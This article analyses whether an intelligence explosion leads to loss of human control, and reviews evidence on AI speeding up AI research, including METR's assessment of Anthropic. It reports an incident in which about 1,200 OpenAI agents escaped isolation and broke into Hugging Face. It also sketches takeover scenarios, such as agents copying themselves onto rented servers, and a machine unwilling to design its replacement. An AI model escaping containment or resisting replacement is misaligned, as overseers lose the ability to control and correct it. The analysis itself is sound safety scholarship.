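# Does an intelligence explosion imply near-term loss of human control, and how accurate have singularity dates been?

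## The argument, its steps and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress fit into months or less. Many people who take the possibility seriously also think humans would lose control of the resulting systems, perhaps within a few years. Forecasters have put dates on a related event, the "singularity", since 1960. These claims are separate, because AI progress could speed up without exploding, and an explosion might not end human control.

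The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

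Good wrote that this last sentence holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. People who quote Good usually leave out the condition, according to a book extract on Gizmodo. The philosopher Toby Ord also ends the quotation just before the condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

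In the full passage, including the proviso, Good argues for an intelligence explosion but not for a loss of control. He makes docility a condition of the machine's being useful, without claiming that the machine will be docile or that it will rebel. The condition is demanding because the machine itself is to supply the method of control, so people would have to be able to trust its advice before they had that method.

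Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he saw the machine as a rescue at least as much as a threat. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) added that the process might stall because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, and wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations.

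### The chain of steps

Anyone who wants to get from Good's explosion to an imminent loss of human control therefore has to add premises. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. AI systems come to do AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.
2. Their work speeds up AI progress.
3. The speed-up feeds on itself for long enough to carry AI far past human ability.
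4. The resulting systems act against human control, or people hand control to them.
5. People cannot stop the systems or take control back.
6. All of this happens within a few years.

Good's passage covers the first three steps, and his proviso marks the spot where the fourth would go. (He also had a view on timing, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.)

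Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. This is a feedback loop of the kind in step 2, but it did not cause people to lose oversight of the chip industry. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss the chip example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They think AI may differ because AI systems could take over a growing share of the tasks involved in making their successors, until each improvement speeds up nearly the whole process. Evidence that AI already helps researchers does not settle whether this will happen, which is the question in step 3.

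The move from step 3 to step 4 needs the same care. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, list loss of control as one of three ways an explosion would raise the risks from AI, but they do not say that an explosion entails it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each transition in this type of argument needs its own empirical or theoretical support, and that evidence for one transition is not evidence for the whole sequence.

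### What improves when AI improves

Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs fit a body of examples or score well on set tasks. Progress depends on four inputs. Computing power, or "compute", limits how large a network developers can train and how many experiments they can run. Better algorithms produce a more capable system with the same compute. Data provides the examples and tasks. The fourth input is the researchers and engineers who find the algorithms, prepare the data and choose which experiments to run.

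AI that can do AI R&D could add greatly to the last of these inputs. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such a developer now employs thousands. The calculation covers only the size of this workforce. Progress may not speed up in proportion, because a million researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same chips.

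The same paper explains why most recent discussion concerns software. A developer can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A feedback loop based on algorithms and data can therefore run much faster than one that depends on factories.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones, with or without people taking part. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", counting cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Others reserve the term for something more advanced. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described "full" recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors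 with minimal human guidance, and reported in August 2026 that the industry had not yet reached it. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, so readers of a headline announcing that it has begun need to know which sense the writer means.

Here, as in Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion means recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Some authors use the phrase more broadly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies it to decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development compressed into years or months. That is a larger claim, because AI could advance quickly in software while medicine or materials science were still held back by laboratories, supply chains and regulators. Chan and colleagues allow for this outcome.

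Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, a slightly weaker standard than Good's "all". The term refers to a level of ability, while "explosion" refers to how fast ability grows, so superintelligence could arrive slowly, and an explosion could stop before reaching it. An AI that excels in only one field is not superintelligent. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

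### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Suppose that AI ability doubles in one year, then again in six months, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings occur within two years, and the model is undefined after that. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. Researchers who use such models think that reality would depart from the curve before then, because of a limit that the equations leave out. The infinite value shows where the model must break down, but it is a poor guide to what the world would look like on that date.

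In a second sense, "singularity" means a point beyond which people cannot foresee what will happen. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who made the word popular, compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and thought that people living beforehand could not describe what came after. Good thought that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and similarly asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

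In forecasts, "singularity" usually means the arrival of superhuman AI or of change too fast to foresee. It is also used for Good's idea. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity". Using one word for both makes dates hard to compare, since a forecaster who expects superhuman AI in a given year may not expect it to come through an explosion. It also makes them hard to check. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, he cannot have meant an infinite quantity, and anyone scoring an old prediction against his remark would first have to decide what the prediction was about.

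### Loss of control and AI takeover

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that shape important outcomes. Official definitions differ on how permanent the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by Bengio, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires even less. A safety-engineering paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), quotes it as covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or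 shut down a model", which could include losing control of a single system for a few hours.

According to the 2026 report, loss of control would require AI systems to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, concerns propensity. An intelligence explosion would most directly affect capability. It would produce very able systems, but would not by itself determine what they pursue or how much access people give them.

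The report's main discussion covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. It distinguishes this from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups both under one heading, as does step 4 of the chain.

Paul Christiano's definition of an AI takeover is narrower and more dramatic. Christiano helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave his definition in Toronto on 9 November 2026 (date from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). In a takeover, Christiano said, AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth in the way humans are today. He said that an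 attempt by him, a member of the audience or Donald Trump to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military.

Every takeover in this sense is a loss of control, but a loss of control need not be a takeover. For example, a group of AI agents might copy themselves onto rented servers around the world, where no one could remove them, and do little except keep running. The Safety Report's definition plausibly covers this case, since the agents would be permanently outside anyone's control, but Christiano's does not, because governments would still be in power. The probability of a takeover therefore cannot exceed the probability of a loss of control, and a forecast of one cannot be used as a forecast of the other.

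The word "anyone" in the report's definition matters too. If a superintelligent system obeys one general or chief executive, everybody else may be helpless, but the system is still under someone's control. Chan and colleagues treat this danger separately, as an erosion of the checks on power within and between states and companies.

A temporary escape also falls short of the report's standard. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skills, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues say the incident illustrates how AI systems can get past containment. They warn of a loss of control in which more capable systems would keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure, in persistent networks that people struggled to contain.

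### Median and conditional forecasts

A forecaster's median date for an event is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. For a group, "the median" usually means the middle date when the members' dates are put in order. A median doesn't show the spread around it. Someone with a median of 2045 may still think there is a 10% chance that the event will happen before 2030. A forecaster who thinks an event will probably never happen has no median date for it, however soon the danger might come if it does happen.

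A forecast also has to be about the right event. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a widely noticed forecast. He puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. His median for step 1 is therefore before the end of 2028, but the forecast includes no probability that progress would then explode or that people would lose control.

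A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event on the assumption that another occurs. Christiano's best-known number is conditional. He said that if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual probability is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the very fastest route, but he still calls the risk within three years "high". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes at length from an interview in which Christiano made another conditional claim. He said that if a rapid intelligence explosion led to superintelligence, people would quite likely become unable to control the systems at some point along the way. This claim concerns the link from step 3 to steps 4 and 5.

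The probability of losing control through an intelligence explosion is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the conditional probability of losing control if one happens. For illustration, someone who gives an explosion a 40% chance, and loss of control a 50% chance if there is an explosion, should give a 20% chance to losing control in this way. The total probability of losing control also includes any chance of losing it without an explosion.

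### How the claims come apart

Suppose that AI makes AI research three times as fast and that the gain then levels off. A year's progress would take four months, which would strain regulators and competitors. In this case, steps 1 and 2 of the chain hold but step 3 fails, because people still choose what to work on, check the results and decide what to release. Axios described a similar division of labour in August 2026, in which humans selected the research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. People have less time to notice mistakes when progress is faster, but they can still correct them.

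An explosion without a takeover is also logically possible. AI could pass human ability within months and still accept correction, as Good hoped in 1959 when he wrote of giving machines the aim of serving human beings. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems might speed up safety research along with everything else. Alternatively, developers might pause at agreed levels of capability to run tests before going on. Such a world could still go badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as one of several challenges an explosion would bring. A state could, for example, use obedient AI to turn a small military lead into a decisive one and take power.

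Loss of control does not require an intelligence explosion. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which institutions delegate one consequential decision after another to AI until people can no longer realistically take those decisions back. This can happen even if progress is slow and no single disaster occurs. They add that people who delegate decisions can still reverse course as long as they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that are able to revise the arrangement. Even AI systems that are not superintelligent could be hard to control if organisations used them at sufficient scale or connected them to sufficiently important decisions.

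## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI systems already do much of the daily work at the companies that build them, so step 1 of the chain holds at least in part. Step 2, the claim that this work makes AI improve faster, is harder to check because the companies keep most of the relevant data private and people often quote different measures as though they were the same. In the autumn of 2026, employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI made them about twelve times as productive, while outside investigators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since the first measures employees' productivity and the second measures how fast the models improve.

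### Four measures of AI's contribution

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Research may have sped up much less than this suggests. A model can write code that a person would have written almost as quickly, or code for a minor experiment that nobody would otherwise have run. Researchers also have to choose questions, wait for results and interpret them.

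A broader measure is the share of tasks that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes telling the public how much of the company's AI R&D is performed by AI. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also depends on how research is divided into tasks, and a quarter of the tasks may account for much more or much less than a quarter of the value.

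Labour uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. Anthropic gave a fourfold figure for its Mythos model. Redwood Research's response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), calls an uplift of that size very unlikely. It explains that if the uplift were 4, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having no AI but a technical staff who work four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

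AI-attributable acceleration, the quantity that matters for step 2, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance because developers use AI in AI R&D. Estimating it requires knowing how fast models are improving and how fast they would improve if researchers had no help from AI. Nobody can observe the second rate directly.

Converting one of these measures into another requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate labour uplift from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and found that every standard economic model he tried then implied an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone.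 Some of his colleagues disagree. If AI uses more lines than a person would to do the same job, the eightfold increase overstates the gain.

### From uplift to acceleration

AI can make researchers' labour much more productive and still speed up research only modestly. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the work of improving a model go 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, perhaps because it consists of waiting for experiments to run. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 45 days plus 55/12 days, or just under 50 days, so the whole process would run about twice as fast.

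These percentages are invented for illustration. If AI did its 55% of the work instantly, the process would still take 45 days, making it only 2.2 times faster. If AI sped up that 55% threefold instead of twelvefold, the process would take about 63 days, making it 1.6 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much of the work AI cannot speed up than on how much it speeds up the rest. For the process to run 4 times faster with the same twelvefold help, the unaided share would have to shrink from 45% to about 18%.

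Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from an acceleration in AI capabilities to the uplift needed to produce it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. Her premise was that AI capabilities depend on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra estimated that they had to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

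Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula from economics, in which labour and experiments matter about equally and output grows with the square root of each. If the supply of experiments stays the same, researchers need 4 times the labour to find improvements twice as fast, and 9 times to find them three times as fast. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Taking this into account, Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic would now require an uplift of perhaps 10, and called the number very uncertain.

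The Cobb-Douglas model has no ceiling like the one in the 100-day example, so more labour always brings more progress, though the gains shrink. The models give fairly similar results for a doubling of labour, but their results would differ sharply if AI labour became a hundred times more plentiful, which matters for step 3.

### Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up

Cotra noted that her figure of 10 fits well with Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model reported that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

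The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress, so it cannot also be evidence for the doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, which saw the polls, considered them very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and an individual who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

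In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about work today. METR's follow-up, from February 2026, found signs of a speed-up, but many developers by then did not want to do tasks without AI, and METR thought its data too weak to show how large the gain was. The original trial is still a reason for caution about self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

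Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI let them work 3 times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected such a gap, because people may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, and so complete many more tasks without producing much more value. METR also gave tentative reasons to think that even the lower answers were too high.

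Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and their framing, and thought its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got much better evidence when Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

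The investigators saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, headcounts, code volumes and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list at length, including its statement that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive.

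The main public measurement uses an index of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models gained as many points in one year as they had in the previous two. This amounts to two years of progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

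METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This judgement was more cautious than the confidence interval, which covers only statistical noise in the scores and not the possibility that the index measures ability poorly or that the earlier period is a poor baseline. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff did not all agree.

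The estimate depends heavily on three internal models whose training ended between July and October 2026. They raised the acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 given in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document on tests and risks published with the model). Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

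### Doubts about the doubling

METR repeated the calculation using different statistical methods, using other sets of benchmarks and leaving out some models. Almost every version still gave about 2, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These checks make it less likely that one odd test or model produced the result, but every version covers the same company and uses much the same data.

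Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. When he allowed for this jump, the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. His reply answers the charge that METR relied on a fragile trend line, but outside readers still can't choose between 1.4 and 1.9 because the deciding evidence is not public.

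Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when one compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the doubling reflects a slow start, and METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

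The most important reservation is that the index covers work that is easy to grade, such as a coding problem with a correct answer, and progress on vaguer work may not have doubled. Rodriguez points out that the index can also understate progress. AI's scores in mathematics are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

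### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even if Anthropic's progress did double, AI might not have been the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but METR does not think these could explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

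The share applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, each year now brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace. On a simple reading, AI supplies 0.8 of that extra year and other causes supply 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). Applying the same share to Ord's figure of 1.4 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.3. Step 2 holds in both cases, but the speedup from AI is much smaller with Ord's figure.

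Only part of the case for the 80% figure is public. The public evidence includes timing and the interviews. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and one researcher told METR that his colleagues had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI could plausibly speed up research this way without having better ideas than people, because experiments that take little effort let researchers test hunches they would once have dropped. But the timing and interviews would look much the same if AI had caused half of the acceleration, so the 80% figure rests on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

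METR found that people were still central to the work, and staff told its investigators that AI sped up R&D mainly by assisting researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this area. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's tasks, because a supervised agent can lead many small tasks without making a major advance on its own.

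METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could hand other developers "a roadmap". METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

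The public part of the assessment therefore gives good evidence that one company's models improved faster over one year on tasks with checkable answers. It also gives reasonable evidence that AI was the main cause, but this is much harder to check. It does not cover whether other developers have sped up as much. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Several forecasters moved to earlier dates after reading the report, which requires also judging whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration.

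### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic has to decide whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated its progress, because its safety policy ties stronger security and monitoring to that threshold. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the fastest sustained rate of capability progress from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause. Because an expected doubling counts, Anthropic can declare the threshold met before it has measured one.

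Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company sounded less sure of this rating than before, partly because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for the tests to be informative.

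METR, which also had access to a private version of the August report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez gives the clearest example. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

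Anthropic published lower but compatible figures in the following weeks. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, which is consistent with METR's 1.9. These estimates also include different models, so the sequence from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 does not show that the acceleration itself rose by that much during the autumn.

Anthropic's position changed in November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a filing the next day it said it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the card is about one model, while the company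 based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The filing therefore shows that the people with the fullest access to the data expect a doubling, but it is not a second measurement of it. A company can face legal consequences for false statements to investors, but it also has good reason to describe risks generously in a prospectus. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of the speed of its progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

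### Tests of AI working alone

AI systems look less impressive when they have to do research without much human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that agents may be able to carry out experiments well before they can reliably produce findings that experts accept.

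METR obtained a similar result using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where progress is easy to measure. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, increased speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

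METR summarised each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The estimates ran from $0 to $3,300, so even the best models were cheaper than people only for small improvements. The human cost is a rough estimate, and the models had to start from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times.

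Neither test contradicts METR's assessment of Anthropic. The agents in the tests worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers choose the questions, throw away the bad ideas and use AI for the rest. An agent that seldom produces a good paper can still save its user weeks of programming. Both tests also used older models than the internal ones Anthropic was using by October. The tests are, however, evidence against the idea that AI could already take over the whole research loop.

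OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a human to intervene. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

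Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. It mainly criticizes a METR chart showing how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The chart uses tasks with results that a computer can score. Real work is messier, and Naam found that AI could complete only much shorter pieces of it. He also found that between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

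Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparably detailed figures, so his argument does not directly test METR's estimate of a doubling. But it is relevant to METR's reservation about well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models resemble OpenAI's in this respect, their benchmark scores could be rising twice as fast while their usefulness in open-ended research rises much more slowly. A feedback loop depends on how fast that usefulness rises, because a better model speeds up the next round only as far as it improves the research that people need done.

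## When self-improvement would grow explosively

A better AI system can speed up the work on its successor, but the next improvements may be harder to find. Step 3 of the chain depends on which effect is stronger. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it, but if the added difficulty has the larger effect, progress slows even when AI does all of the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

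### The growth equation

Many models of self-improvement start from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how that speed depends on A. If r is 0, AI improves by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth falls. If r is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, the percentage growth itself keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a definite date, called the finite-time singularity.

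Suppose A is 1 at the start and k is 1 per year. For any r other than 1, the equation's solution is A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)), where t is the time in years. With r = 0.8, this is (1 + 0.2t)^5, which reaches 32 after five years. With r = 1, A grows as e^t and reaches about 148 in the same time. With r = 1.2, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, and A becomes infinite at five years because the denominator reaches zero.

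| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The three curves are hard to tell apart at first. The first doubling takes 8.9 months with r = 0.8, 8.3 months with r = 1 and 7.8 months with r = 1.2, and no present measure of AI capability is precise enough to separate them. After that, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last in the first case and 13% less time in the third. (The series in the first section, in which each doubling took half as long as the one before, corresponds to r = 2.)

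A one-time increase in k can also look like a high value of r for a while. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, AI tools may have raised k once, in which case progress will continue at the new pace, or r may be above 1, in which case the pace will keep rising.

### From human researchers to AI labour

The growth equation does not explain why r should have one value and not another. For that, modellers have turned to semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress when ideas become harder to find. Ord sets out how the theory applies to AI. Its central equation is:

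dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery or get in each other's way, so with λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about a fifth.

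If the number of researchers stays constant, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology has still grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and so the supply of labour, to grow exponentially too. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used a similar loop between people and ideas to model the past million years, and found that it produced growth towards a singularity. Heinz von Foerster had fitted the same growth pattern to world population in 1960.

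AI could close the loop much faster, because a better algorithm immediately lets the same chips do more research. Suppose that AI does all of the work. The amount of research labour, L, is then the available compute, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, which is now what A measures. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays constant, δC^λ is also constant and replaces k. The equation then has the same form as before, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour from a more efficient AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Holding compute constant is a simplification, but a reasonable one if efficiency improves much faster than companies can add chips.

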